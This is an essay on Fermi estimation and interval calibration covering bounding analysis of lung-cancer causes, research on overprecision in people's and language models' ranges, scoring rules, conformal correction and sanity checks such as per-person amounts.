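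The geometric mean suits bounds that are about equally secure, and those of the first range weren't. The lower bound in that range allowed for Paraguay being a city, although drmaciver was already "pretty sure" it had more than a million people. A lower bound of 1 million would have given a geometric mean of 3.9 million, with an error ratio of 1.8. The ordinary average hardly depends on the lower bound, and it did well on the first range because the upper bound happened to be about twice the true figure.

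The same problem affects an example in *Fermi Estimates* (Muehlhauser, 2013). Muehlhauser is confident that the average 15-year-old watches more than 2 minutes and less than 400 minutes of television a day, and takes the geometric mean, about 28 minutes, as the estimate. But the post also lists 30 minutes, 3 hours and 5 hours as believable answers, and 28 minutes is below all of them. Two minutes is a much safer bound than 400. Before taking a geometric mean, it helps to check that you would be about equally surprised to find the true value beyond either bound.

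### Choosing a value by the cost of being wrong

The middle of the range is the right choice only if errors in both directions are about equally bad. Somebody cooking for a group should aim high, since too little food leaves people hungry, but it's better to aim low when salting a dish because salt can be added later and can't be removed. drmaciver recommends giving the upper bound when an employer will treat an estimate as a promise.

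When decisions are repeated, it also matters how much you can learn from each error. A buyer who isn't in love with a house can start with a low offer, because the seller's reaction shows how far off it was. If the offer is too high, the buyer may overpay by tens of thousands of pounds and might never find out.

For errors whose cost grows in proportion to their size, there is an exact rule. Suppose each unit by which the choice is too low costs *a*, and each unit by which it is too high costs *b*. Raising the choice by one unit saves *a* if the true value is higher and wastes *b* if it is lower. It is therefore worth raising the choice until the probability that the true value is below it reaches

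a ÷ (a + b)

If a missing meal is three times as bad as a wasted one, the cook should prepare enough to have a 75% chance of feeding everyone. Preparing enough for the top of a 90% range, with a 5% chance of error at each end, makes sense only if a missing meal is 19 times as bad as a wasted one.

### What narrowing can't do

The blogger drmaciver lowered the upper bound from 50 million to 15 million in two steps, using only what he or she already believed about Paraguay. Spelling out existing beliefs this way can show which missing fact matters most. Here the lower bound depended almost entirely on whether Paraguay was a country, which takes a few seconds to look up. Settling that question raised the bound thirtyfold.

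Asking more rounds of questions without learning new facts adds no evidence, however precise the result looks. Testing the geometric mean of the two bounds and discarding one side halves the range on a logarithmic scale. If the range starts as one to a billion, six such cuts leave an upper bound only 1.4 times the lower one. Nobody should expect to know an unfamiliar number that closely by asking themselves six questions.

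Each cut can also exclude the true value. Suppose each cut has a 5% chance of removing the true value if it is still in the range. After six cuts, the probability that the range still contains it is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. To raise that to 90%, the chance of error per cut would have to fall to about 1.7%.

This calculation treats each cut as a new risk, but cuts on the same side can share the same risk. Anyone who is 95% sure that Paraguay has fewer than 15 million people must be at least 95% sure that it has fewer than 25 million. If the estimator judges each bound from scratch, only the final bound on each side matters. With 95% confidence in each, the range should contain the truth at least 90% of the time, however many cuts it took. It is therefore worth reconsidering both final bounds, even if each step felt safe. Even then, people are usually too confident, as experiments on hit rates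 have found.

Muehlhauser's estimate of American car sales shows how wrong a confident bound can be. For one step, Muehlhauser needed the average number of towns with at least 10,000 people in each US county. Muehlhauser was "pretty sure" it was between 10 and 5,000, and chose 300 as the middle. Multiplying that by an estimated 2,500 counties gave 750,000 towns. A commenter found that the actual number was about 2,900. The US has about 3,100 counties, so the true average was just under one such town per county, and even the lower bound was nearly eleven times too high. Muehlhauser immediately rejected the final estimate of a billion new cars a year. The true figure was about 5.5 million.

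Another commenter pointed out that 750,000 towns of that size would need at least 7.5 billion inhabitants. The United States had about 300 million people, so it could have had at most 30,000 such towns, a bound that requires no intuition about counties.

### Using a total to limit its parts

In *The neglected art of bounding analysis* (2001), Granger Morgan, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that analysts of environmental health risks should use totals in a similar way. They usually start with a pollutant's release, estimate people's exposure to it, and then estimate the number of deaths. When the science is poor, the estimates can be so uncertain that those for separate causes add up to more deaths than actually occurred. Morgan proposed using what is known about the main causes to limit how many deaths the poorly understood ones could account for.

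Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004), in *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks*, applied this to lung cancer, which killed about 159,200 people in the United States in 2000. They sought a ceiling on the share of these deaths due to all the minor or poorly understood causes combined, including diesel exhaust, arsenic, nickel and air pollution. Analysts could then use the ceiling as a "reality check" on an estimate for any one of them.

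Their preprint, *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk*, explains the inputs:

| Cause | Lower limit | Upper limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, including passive smoking | 70% | 95% | Judgement, around an official estimate of 83% |
| Radon, a radioactive gas, in homes | 2% | 21% | 95% confidence interval from a National Research Council report |
| Asbestos at work | 1% | 5% | Several rough estimates |
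| None of these or any other carcinogen | 1.4% | 1.4% | Assumed rate of 3 deaths per 100,000 unexposed people |

Some of these inputs were themselves Fermi estimates. Nobody records how many lung cancers asbestos causes, so one estimate started from mesothelioma, a cancer closely linked to asbestos. Death certificates recorded 2,384 mesothelioma deaths in 2000. In a review of asbestos lawsuits, 7% of the claims concerned lung cancer and 3% mesothelioma. Multiplying 2,384 by 7/3 gives about 5,560 lung-cancer deaths from asbestos, or 3.5% of the total.

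The figure of 3 deaths per 100,000 was even rougher. Non-smokers typically died of lung cancer at a rate of about 5 or 6 per 100,000, and Ha-Duong and colleagues judged that some past exposure probably explained at least half of those deaths.

### Where the 3.2% came from

Ha-Duong and colleagues used an optimisation program to calculate the ceiling, but simple arithmetic gives the same result. They set the lower limit for each cause at the share of deaths due to that cause alone, and the upper limit at the share in which it could have played any part. They also assumed that no death had more than two possible causes.

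1. Of all the deaths, 1.4% had no outside cause, which leaves 98.6%.
2. Smoking alone, radon alone and asbestos alone account for 70%, 2% and 1%, or 73% in total. That leaves 25.6%.
3. Each of the remaining deaths has two possible causes, so there are 2 × 25.6 = 51.2 percentage points of causes to hand out.
4. To reach its upper limit, smoking needs another 25 points, radon 19 and asbestos 4, which makes 48.
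5. That leaves 3.2 points for everything else.

The ceiling is therefore 3.2%, or about 5,100 deaths a year. Ha-Duong and colleagues compared it with a projection that diesel exhaust would cause 1,787 cancers a year. That is about 1.1% of lung-cancer deaths, which is below the ceiling. They wrote that if an estimate for the minor causes exceeded the ceiling, analysts should re-examine its assumptions and limit its upper bound.

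### The dispute over the bound

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2004), in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, advised against using the method in this form. His main complaint was that nobody had defined the bounds. If Ha-Duong and colleagues were completely certain that smoking caused at least 70% of the deaths, he wanted to know how they knew and why the bound wasn't 75%. If they weren't, he wanted to know how sure they were and why it wasn't 67%. Greenland suspected that they chose 70% simply because it was a round number, and that people who counted in twelves would have chosen 8/12 (67%) or 9/12 (75%).

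That may sound like quibbling over a few percentage points, but the ceiling itself is only 3.2%. Repeating the arithmetic with other inputs gives very different answers:

| Change to the analysis | Ceiling on minor causes |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| Smoking alone causes at least 67% | 6.2% |
| Smoking alone causes at least 75% | None: the inputs contradict one another |
| The same people tend to have all three exposures | As low as 0.7% |
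| A death may have three or more possible causes | 25.6% |

Lowering the limit for smoking by three points nearly doubles the ceiling, while raising it by five leaves too few ambiguous deaths for the known causes to reach their upper limits.

Greenland also objected to the assumption that exposures were independent, meaning smokers were no more likely than others to live with radon or work with asbestos. Unhealthy habits, homes and jobs tend to go together. The assumption affects how many people escape all three exposures, and therefore how many deaths count as having no outside cause. With Ha-Duong and colleagues' exposure rates, 26% of people escape all three if the exposures are independent. If the exposures overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 50% and the ceiling would fall to 0.7%.

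The limit of two causes per death matters most because the low ceiling depends on it. If a death can have three or more possible causes, the causes no longer share a fixed total of 51.2 points, and the minor ones could have played a part in all 25.6% of the ambiguous deaths. Greenland complained that Ha-Duong and colleagues gave no reason for the limit except a lack of information, and didn't indicate whether it affected the result.

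Finally, Greenland rejected using the ceiling to test other studies. If another estimate is above 3.2%, the bound itself might be wrong. Greenland preferred a full probability analysis, in which a small change to an uncertain limit would make little difference because little probability lies near it.

In *Response to Sander Greenland's Critique of Bounding Analysis*, Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan (2004) replied that they had never meant to replace such an analysis. Their method was for causes with too little data to support one. They also said that a bound was the highest or lowest share an expert believed possible, not a confidence interval, so naturally 70% was below the published estimates. They added that the numbers were only illustrative, and that interviews with experts were already producing different ones.

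This is a reasonable defence of bounding in general, because rough limits are often the best available and a detailed probability model built on guesses can be just as arbitrary. But it doesn't justify the 3.2% figure. Ha-Duong and colleagues had told analysts to question any estimate above it, so they were using it as more than an illustration. The claim that smoking "must" cause at least 70% of deaths is also still an expert's belief, and we need to know how often such beliefs are wrong.

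Casman and colleagues also reported dropping the two-cause limit and the optimisation. Their new rule appears to subtract the lower limits for the known causes from the total. They don't mention in their reply that, with the original inputs, this rule gives a ceiling of about 26%, eight times the published one.

### Which parts were hard?

The number of deaths was the most reliable part of the analysis. Death certificates cover nearly every death in the United States, and although doctors sometimes misdiagnose lung cancer, the count is unlikely to be far off. No cause can account for more deaths than occurred, so the total is an upper bound on the deaths from each cause taken separately.

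The shares of deaths attributed to different causes can properly add up to more than 100%. Epidemiologists attribute a death to a cause if it would not have happened without that cause, and some deaths need two. If a smoker who lived with radon would have survived if either had been absent, the death counts towards both. The official estimate of 83% for smoking includes such deaths, so even if it were exactly right, it wouldn't show that smoking alone caused 70% of the deaths. The ceiling of 26% therefore isn't certain either, although it is much safer than 3.2%.

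None of the limits for the known causes was firm, not even the one for radon, which came with a confidence interval. In *Lung Cancer Attributable to Indoor Radon Exposure in France*, one risk model attributed 2% of French lung-cancer deaths in 1999 to radon, with a 90% range of 0.3% to 4.4%. Another attributed 12%, with a range of 11% to 13%. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one of them leaves out the most important uncertainty, the choice of model.

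Even the division between known and minor causes was uncertain. The American radon estimates came from studies of miners, many of whom had also breathed diesel exhaust. In *Radon-induced lung cancer deaths may be overestimated* (2017), Cao, MacNaughton and colleagues estimated that allowing for the exhaust would reduce the deaths attributed to radon by 9% to 26%. Reducing radon's upper limit by 26% would raise the 3.2% ceiling to 8.7%.

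If analysts had enforced the ceiling, they could have rejected a later estimate for diesel exhaust. Vermeulen, Silverman and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure-Response Estimates for Diesel Engine Exhaust and Lung Cancer Mortality*, combined three studies of American truckers and miners and estimated that diesel might cause about 6% of lung-cancer deaths in the United States and Britain. That is nearly twice the ceiling for all the minor causes together. The estimate is rough, since most of it comes from applying the workers' risks to the much lower levels in city air. It doesn't prove the ceiling wrong, but the ceiling was too weak to count as evidence against it. A ceiling of 26% would have allowed the diesel estimate, and even one four times as large.

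## How often do people's ranges contain the true value?

Ranges that people say they are 90% sure of contain the true value only about half the time. Moore and Healy call this *overprecision*. Experts are nearly as prone to it as novices. People do better when they set each bound separately, or when they rate their confidence in a range after giving it, but most of their ranges are still too narrow.

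### Scoring a range

It is easy to get the right hit rate with useless ranges. Someone asked for ten 90% ranges could answer "between zero and infinity" nine times and give an impossible range for the tenth, for a hit rate of exactly 90%. Judging ranges only by how narrow they are doesn't work either, because the narrowest possible range is a single number, which is nearly always wrong.

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) gives the example of a house that sells for $500,000. One person had estimated $480,000 to $520,000 and another $200,000 to $800,000. Both ranges contain the price, but only the first would help a buyer decide what to offer. If the house had sold for $525,000, many people would still prefer the first range, even though it would not contain the price.

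A score named after the statistician Robert Winkler combines the two measures. It adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so lower scores are better:

width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the true value

Here α is the probability of a miss implied by the stated confidence, and the distance is zero if the range contains the true value. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each dollar by which the range misses adds as much to the score as 20 dollars of width. At a price of $525,000, the narrow range scores 40,000 + 20 × 5,000 = 140,000, and the wide one scores 600,000. The wide range would have the lower, better score only if the price were above $548,000 or below $452,000.

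The multiplier of 20 gives people a reason to state the range they believe. Making the range a dollar too narrow costs a net 19 dollars, while making it a dollar too wide costs one, so people minimize their expected cost by setting each bound to leave a 5% chance that the true value lies beyond it.

A score in dollars can't be added to one in years, so for Fermi estimates it makes more sense to measure a range's width and its distance from the true value in orders of magnitude.

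Judging one person's calibration takes many ranges. A perfectly calibrated person giving 90% ranges would miss at least one question out of four 34% of the time, yet an essay on overprecision by the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern opens with a four-question test and tells readers who miss one that they were overprecise on it. Missing five or more out of ten is much stronger evidence, since a calibrated person would do that only about once in 600 tests. The answers also need checking. One question asked for the height of an aircraft carrier, and a reader noticed that the answer key gave the ship's width.

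### Do experts do better?

In the studies that McKenzie and colleagues reviewed, 90% ranges usually contained the true value between 30% and 60% of the time. They mention an American manufacturer that used its marketing staff's range for future sales to plan a factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet the demand.

Most of these studies asked students about things they had little reason to know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant. To test whether knowledge helps, McKenzie and colleagues gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group had expertise in one set but not the other. This design keeps differences in age or general caution from being mistaken for an effect of expertise.

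On questions with percentages as answers, experts' 90% ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experts did know more, as the middles of their ranges were closer to the true values. That should have made their ranges more likely to contain the true value, but they also gave narrower ranges, which made this less likely. On questions about quantities, experts' ranges were better centred but no narrower, and they contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 36% for novices.

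An expert's range is therefore more informative than a novice's, but that doesn't make it a reliable 90% range. People still expect experts' ranges to contain the true value more often than novices' ranges do. When McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students, the students predicted a hit rate of about 75% for experts and 48% for novices.

McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which experts and well-informed novices forecast exchange rates. The forecasters' 90% ranges contained the true value between 40% and 56% of the time, with no difference between the groups, and the experts' ranges were no narrower than the novices'. Professional auditors did much better in another study, where their 98% ranges contained the true value 93% of the time. They had received detailed training in stating probabilities and could revise their answers, so their expertise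 may not explain the result.

Familiarity with the quantity itself seems to help more. In *Overconfidence in Estimation*, Block and Harper (1991) asked students for ranges with a 50% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it 49% of the time for things the students had seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, but only 29% of the time for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore. The students did give wider ranges for unfamiliar quantities, but these were still far too narrow. The upper bound was typically 3.6 times the lower one, compared with 1.7 times for familiar quantities. A warning not to be overconfident raised the success rate on unfamiliar quantities to 38%.

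That is bad news for Fermi estimation, since people mostly use it for quantities they have never seen.

### Changing the question

Soll and Klayman (2004) found that the amount of overprecision depends greatly on how researchers ask for the range. They asked some people for a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, and others for two separate bounds, one they were 90% sure was too low and one they were 90% sure was too high. The two requests should produce the same range, because a 10% chance of error at each end leaves 80% in the middle. But according to Dorst and Mandelkern, the single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time and the ranges from separate bounds 57%.

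This may be because two questions make people search their memory twice. They might think of reasons for a low value while setting one bound and for a high value while setting the other.

Block and Harper tested another explanation for narrow ranges. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had suggested that people start with a best guess and then move the bounds outwards too little, a process known as *anchoring and adjustment*. If this fully explained narrow ranges, making people write down a guess first should not widen them.

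Block and Harper found the opposite. The table shows hit rates for unfamiliar quantities in five experiments.

| What students did before giving a range | 50% ranges | 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 34–35% |
| Made a guess but kept it in mind | – | 35% |
| Wrote down a guess | 42–47% | 40–45% |
| Read somebody else's guess | 27–33% | 31–35% |

Writing the guess down made the difference. In the last experiment, some students also rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who had written a guess rated themselves 3.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who hadn't guessed and 5.1 for those who had read another person's guess. Writing a guess may make people realize how little they know, while reading someone else's seems to reassure them.

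This benefit might not be general. In three later online experiments, some people gave a best guess before their bounds and others gave the bounds first. The order did not significantly change the width of the ranges or how often they contained the true value. Setting the bounds first made the best guess slightly more accurate, by about 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.45). The experiments used only questions with percentages as answers, and the analysis excluded more than half of the 1,312 participants for inattention, incoherent answers and other problems. Still, the results give little support to the common advice that experts should always set their bounds before making a best guess.

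The participants in those experiments also stated how sure they were of each range, instead of aiming for a fixed level. This is the last step of the four-step method that Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested on specialists in public health and ecology:

1. Give a realistic lower limit.
2. Give a realistic upper limit.
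3. Give a best guess.
4. State how confident you are that the range contains the true value.

In three studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 79 experts gave ranges using a four-step method, and their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. That is much closer to 80% than usual, though the older studies used different people and questions. Two of the three studies also tested a three-step version with a fixed confidence level, and the four-step method did better by 0.61 standard deviations. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage might be large or almost nothing.

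Ranges with different stated confidence have to be converted to a common level for comparison, and the conversion adds error. The online experiments used a linear rule to convert ranges to 80% confidence. If someone was 60% sure of a range, the rule moved each bound a third further from the best guess, because 80 is a third more than 60. On a bell curve, each bound would have to move about half further. The linear rule therefore makes some ranges too narrow, which accounts for part of the apparent overprecision. The 80% ranges in these experiments contained the true value 62% to 67% of the time.

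A more elaborate method is to divide the possible answers into bins and ask people how likely each bin is. Earlier research had found that 90% ranges calculated from these answers were wider and contained the true value more often than ranges people gave directly. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), Hu and Simmons questioned whether this meant that people had become less confident. Someone who sees eight bins may feel obliged to give each one some probability, even those that seem impossible, which would widen the calculated range without making the person any less confident.

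Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In one study, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in the bins, some gave a 90% range and some did neither. All of them rated their confidence that the prediction was within five points, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet that paid 40 cents if the prediction was that close. Across ten studies like this, filling in the bins usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons think that dividing up the probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

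The football study also raises doubts about stated ranges in general. People with narrower ranges should have been keener to bet on their predictions, but the correlation between width and betting was only −0.05 for ranges given directly and −0.11 for those calculated from bins. Simple confidence ratings correlated more strongly with betting, at 0.28.

Forecasters could still use bins to get wider ranges. If they only need ranges that contain the true value more often, it may not matter why the ranges are wider. But if people fill bins out of politeness, the width will depend on which bins the researcher offers.

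### Starting from the outside

These experiments suggest that incremental bounding may help, because the estimator considers each bound separately and stops while values near the ends still seem possible. In theory, starting with absurd values may also produce wider ranges. If people adjust a number only until it first becomes believable, those who start at a best guess will stop at the inner edge of what they consider possible, while those who start far outside will stop at the outer edge.

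Welsh and Begg's *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (2018) describes a computer program that narrows a range through repeated choices. The program starts with a very wide range and draws two values from it at random. The user picks the one that seems closer to the truth and states a confidence between 50% and 100%. If the user picks 100 over 200 with complete certainty, the program removes everything above 150, the midpoint. With any lower confidence, it removes nothing. After ten rounds, the remaining range contains every value the user hasn't ruled out.

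In the first experiment, 31 students estimated the number of circles on a screen, which was between 100 and 300. The program started with a range of 0 to 400, and its final ranges contained the true number about 85% of the time. When the same students simply stated a minimum and a maximum, fewer than 30% of their ranges contained it, and two variations on that question did no better.

Most of that gain came from wider ranges. The program's ranges averaged 264 circles wide, compared with 72 to 84 for the other methods. A fixed range of the same width, from 68 to 332, would have contained the true number every time without any input from the students. The hit rate alone therefore shows little more than that the researchers chose a suitable starting range. The students' choices did contain some information, because the program's best guesses based on them correlated at 0.64 with the true numbers,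 while guesses from the other methods had almost no correlation.

In a second experiment, Welsh and Begg tested whether repetition could explain the improvement. Some students gave a minimum and a maximum for the same picture ten times, with 30 other pictures mixed in, and Welsh and Begg combined each student's lowest minimum with their highest maximum. These ranges contained the true value 88.9% of the time, almost the same as the 91.2% for ranges made with the program. Starting from the outside may therefore be no better than asking repeatedly and keeping the extremes, though the program took 3 minutes and the repeated questions took 17.

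Another experiment used factual questions, which are closer to Fermi estimation. The program's ranges contained the true value 72% of the time, compared with 37% when people stated the bounds and a best guess directly. Asking people to imagine that their range was wrong and then revise it raised the 37% only to 39%.

However, Welsh and Begg had used the answers to set the starting ranges, so every starting range contained the true value. For five questions, the range ran from zero to twice the true value, which put the true value exactly in the middle. For another five, it ran from zero to five times the true value. The remaining five had percentages as answers and started at 0 to 100.

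People who use incremental bounding have no such help. Muehlhauser's lower bound for towns per county was too high from the start, and narrowing the range could not have fixed it. Nobody seems to have tested the procedure as drmaciver describes it, with estimators choosing their own starting values and moving a bound back out when they learn something new. The existing results are a reason to expect wider ranges from it, but we can't infer its hit rate from them.

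### Do people mean 90%?

Dorst and Mandelkern argue that overprecision isn't good evidence of overconfidence, because people who state "90%" ranges don't mean 90%. In ordinary conversation, an estimate has to be informative as well as accurate. Someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about half past five says so, rather than giving the safer answer "between five and eight". They think people answer researchers the same way, balancing accuracy with informativeness and mostly ignoring the unfamiliar phrase "90% confidence".

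People value informative ranges. In one experiment, researchers gave respondents two estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and told them the true value was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the true value.

The theory explains why the stated confidence makes so little difference. In Block and Harper's experiments, the ranges of students who gave no guess contained the true value about 35% of the time, whether the researchers asked for 50% or 90% ranges. In both cases, the upper bound was roughly four times the lower one. If those were real 50% ranges and people's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the upper bound of a 90% range should have been about 30 times the lower one.

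It also explains why people have little faith in their own ranges. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated, on average, that six were right. Similarly, *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that people who had given 90% ranges to Teigen and Jørgensen later expected only about half of those ranges to contain the true value. People have no reason to prefer a narrow answer to a wide one when they are asked how many of their ranges were right, so their replies may be a better guide to what they believe.

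Finally, the theory fits Soll and Klayman's result. A narrow range is more informative than a wide one, but "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million" as an answer to a question about a lower bound. People should therefore feel less pressure to be precise when they set the bounds separately.

But if misunderstanding were the only problem, the gap should disappear when people say how confident they really are. It doesn't. In Welsh and Begg's experiments, people gave a range first and then stated their confidence in it, in whatever amount they liked:

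| Task and method | Average stated confidence | Hit rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, three direct methods | 74–76% | 22–27% | 49–52 |
| Facts, bounds then best guess | 67% | 37% | 30 |
| Facts, revised after imagining an error | 65% | 39% | 26 |
| Facts, narrowing by computer | 86% | 72% | 14 |

With separate bounds, the hit rate of 57% was much better than 39%, but still 23 percentage points below the 80% that people had claimed. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues report that people's estimates of their own hit rate fall between their stated confidence and their actual hit rate. Someone who gives 90% ranges, expects 60% of them to contain the true value, and is right 45% of the time has partly misunderstood the question and is also overconfident.

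One reader objected that people are irrational if they understand what a 90% range is, would gain by giving one, and still don't. Dorst replied that most studies don't give people that incentive, and that it is hard to create. Paying people for each range that contains the true value encourages them to give infinitely wide ranges. Paying them for a 90% hit rate overall encourages them to give nine infinite ranges and one that can't contain the true value. Winkler's score avoids both problems, at least for people who understand it and want to maximise their average payment. An experiment that paid people by that score would be a good test of the theory.

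The dispute matters less to people who have to use an estimate, because a planner who relies on a "90%" range will prepare for too few surprises whether the person who wrote it was overconfident or only trying to be helpful. It makes sense to also ask the estimator how many out of ten ranges like this one they would expect to contain the true value.

### Correcting the range afterwards

Language models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested three small commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on FermiEval, a set of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so 3 stands for 1,000. The models' 99% ranges contained the true answer 65% of the time on average.

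Asking for more confidence hardly changed how often the ranges contained the true value. One model, GPT-4o-mini, had hit rates of 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. Block and Harper's students showed a similar pattern.

To explain this, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable spread of possible answers but uses only a slice of it each time. Suppose the slice holds a share β of the total probability, and the model gives the middle 90% of that slice as its 90% range. If the full spread is calibrated, the range will contain the true value 0.9 × β of the time. With β at 0.65, 90% ranges would contain it 59% of the time and 99% ranges 64%. Asking for more confidence could not raise the hit rate above 65%.

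If this is right, asking a model the same question many times would show the full spread, because each answer would come from a different slice. But to be useful, the spread must also be centred near the true value. Fortuna and Bertalanič's small models mostly repeated the same error on a given question, so asking them again would mainly show a spread around the wrong number.

Epstein and colleagues' main correction, *conformal prediction*, doesn't depend on the tunnel explanation. It uses a separate set of questions with known answers:

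1. For each question, measure how far the true answer lies outside the model's range. If it is inside, count its distance from the nearer bound as negative.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. For 99% ranges and 500 questions, take the 496th distance.
4. Move both bounds of every new range outwards by that amount.

If the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, the corrected ranges will contain the true value at least 99% of the time on average. In the tests they came very close to that target. The average Winkler score for 99% ranges, which penalizes both width and misses, fell by 59%, so the improvement in coverage outweighed the added width. But every range grows by the same number of orders of magnitude, including those for easy questions that were already wide enough.

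People can correct their ranges in a similar way. A December 2025 proposal is to state a natural range without worrying about its confidence level, then widen it by a standard amount. In a classic experiment, 50% ranges contained the true value only about 33% of the time. On a bell curve, the middle 33% extends 0.43 standard deviations to each side and the middle 50% extends 0.67, so those ranges should be about 1.5 times as wide. Ranges for positive quantities should be widened on a logarithmic scale.

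The proposal's author tried it on the career passing yards of the American footballer Tom Brady. The natural range was 20,000 to 100,000, and the corrected one was about 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was inside both. We can't learn much about the method from one success, but the example shows how much the correction widens a range. The upper bound went from five times the lower one to more than eleven times.

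A 90% range that contains the true value only half the time needs a larger correction. By the same bell-curve arithmetic, it should be 2.4 times as wide, which agrees well with Soll and Klayman's finding that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been. Widening drmaciver's final range for Paraguay, 3 million to 25 million, by this factor on a logarithmic scale gives about 650,000 to 115 million. drmaciver had started with an upper bound of 50 million, reasoning that Paraguay must be smaller than the UK, and the new upper bound is more than twice that. A standard correction doesn't reflect what somebody knows about a particular question, so it makes sense to narrow the widened range wherever there is a good independent reason for a limit.

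People who have read about overprecision may already have widened their ranges, so applying the standard factor, which comes from people who hadn't, could widen them too much. Estimates of the right factor also differ. Dorst and Mandelkern cite figures between 5 and 17 for the widening needed to reach a 90% hit rate, far above 2.4.

A personal record avoids some of this guesswork. Someone who has recorded 20 of their 90% ranges and the true values could apply the conformal method by calculating the factor by which each true value lay beyond the nearest bound. Values inside the range get a factor below 1. For a 90% target, the correction is the 19th smallest of the 20 factors. If that is 3, the lower bound of a new range is divided by 3 and the upper bound is multiplied by 3, so 3 million to 25 million becomes 1 million to 75 million. With only 20 ranges, the factor could change a lot with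 a different set of questions. A record built on the populations of countries would also be a poor guide to correcting a range for lung-cancer deaths.

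## How do you check whether an estimate is plausible?

A *sanity check* is a quick test of whether a number fits what else you know. You can check its units, try an extreme case, work out the amount per person, compare it with a known total, or make a second estimate from different facts. These checks work well for finding errors of a factor of ten or more, but poorly for small ones. Most students in the studies below didn't check their estimates this way unless asked, though teaching seems to help.

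### Units and extreme cases

The piano-tuner estimate divides 50,000 tunings a year by 1,000 tunings a year per tuner. Multiplying them instead would give 50 million, but the units would include tunings squared, so the result couldn't be a number of tuners.

A units check doesn't test the numbers. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensemaking of physics equations* that it can't detect errors in pure numbers. For example, a pendulum swings back and forth in a time of 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum one metre long, that is 2.0 seconds. Leaving out the 2π gives 0.32 seconds, which has the right unit but is too small by a factor of 6.3.

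Checking an extreme case can reveal errors that a units check misses. In another of Hofmann and colleagues' examples, a 5-kilogram street lamp hangs between two walls from a pair of cables, each at 75 degrees from the vertical. The force on each cable is the lamp's weight divided by twice the cosine of the angle, or about 95 newtons. Someone who wrote sine instead of cosine would get about 25 newtons. The unit would still be right, and the answer would look sensible because it is about half the lamp's weight. The error shows up at an angle of 0 degrees, where both cables hang straight down and each should carry half the weight. The correct formula gives that result, but the formula with sine gives an infinite force.

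A test case is useful only if you know its answer without the formula. An angle of 27 degrees wouldn't help, because most people have no idea what the force should be at that angle.

The same trick works for simple ratios. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) includes a question about how many students each pizza must feed when 16 students share N pizzas. Anyone unsure whether the answer is 16/N or N/16 can try N = 1. A single pizza has to feed all 16 students, so the answer must be 16/N.

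### The amount per person

Large totals are easier to judge when you divide them by the number of people involved. If nobody does this, a misprint can go unnoticed, as one did in Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon's 1975 paper on splitting quantities into factors. The paper gave the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station's contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong wrote in a 1994 footnote that the error had got through proofreading and that other papers had since cited the number without questioning it.

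The United States had about 205 million people in 1970, so 66.5 billion cards would have been more than 300 per person. The contest was only for Philadelphia's high schools. If 200,000 pupils took part, each would have had to send about 330,000 cards. If it took ten seconds to write "Carefree Sugarless Gum" on a card, each pupil would have spent more than 900 hours writing.

The correct total is also surprising, at about 330 cards per pupil. But that is less than an hour's writing, which is believable for a contest with no limit on entries. A reader who went only by a feeling that the number was too big might have rejected both totals, while one who worked out the time per pupil could tell which was plausible.

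MacGregor and Armstrong made a similar slip in the 1994 paper, in a passage about how much people's guesses varied. They converted base-10 logarithms of 1.3 and 1.75 into ratios of 2 and 5.6, but the correct ratios are 20 and 56. A quick check would have caught this error too, because any base-10 logarithm above 1 stands for a ratio above 10.

### Comparing each step with a known total

Muehlhauser's estimate of American car sales came to a billion a year, but the error was already visible in an earlier step. The estimate assumed 2,500 counties, each with 300 towns of at least 10,000 people, which implies a population of at least 7.5 billion, about 25 times the real one.

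A billion new cars a year is also absurd, at more than three for every American, but that only shows there is a mistake somewhere in the chain. Checking the number of towns traces the mistake to one of the first two factors, before the estimator has guessed anything about cars. It also shows the size of the correction, since the product of those two factors has to be at least 25 times smaller.

A reader of the tutorial suggested about one town per county instead of 300, and tested this on Bartow County, Georgia, picked at random. The county had 100,000 people, enough for at most ten such towns, and it seemed to have only one. The change cut the final estimate to about 3 million cars, compared with a true figure of about 5.5 million.

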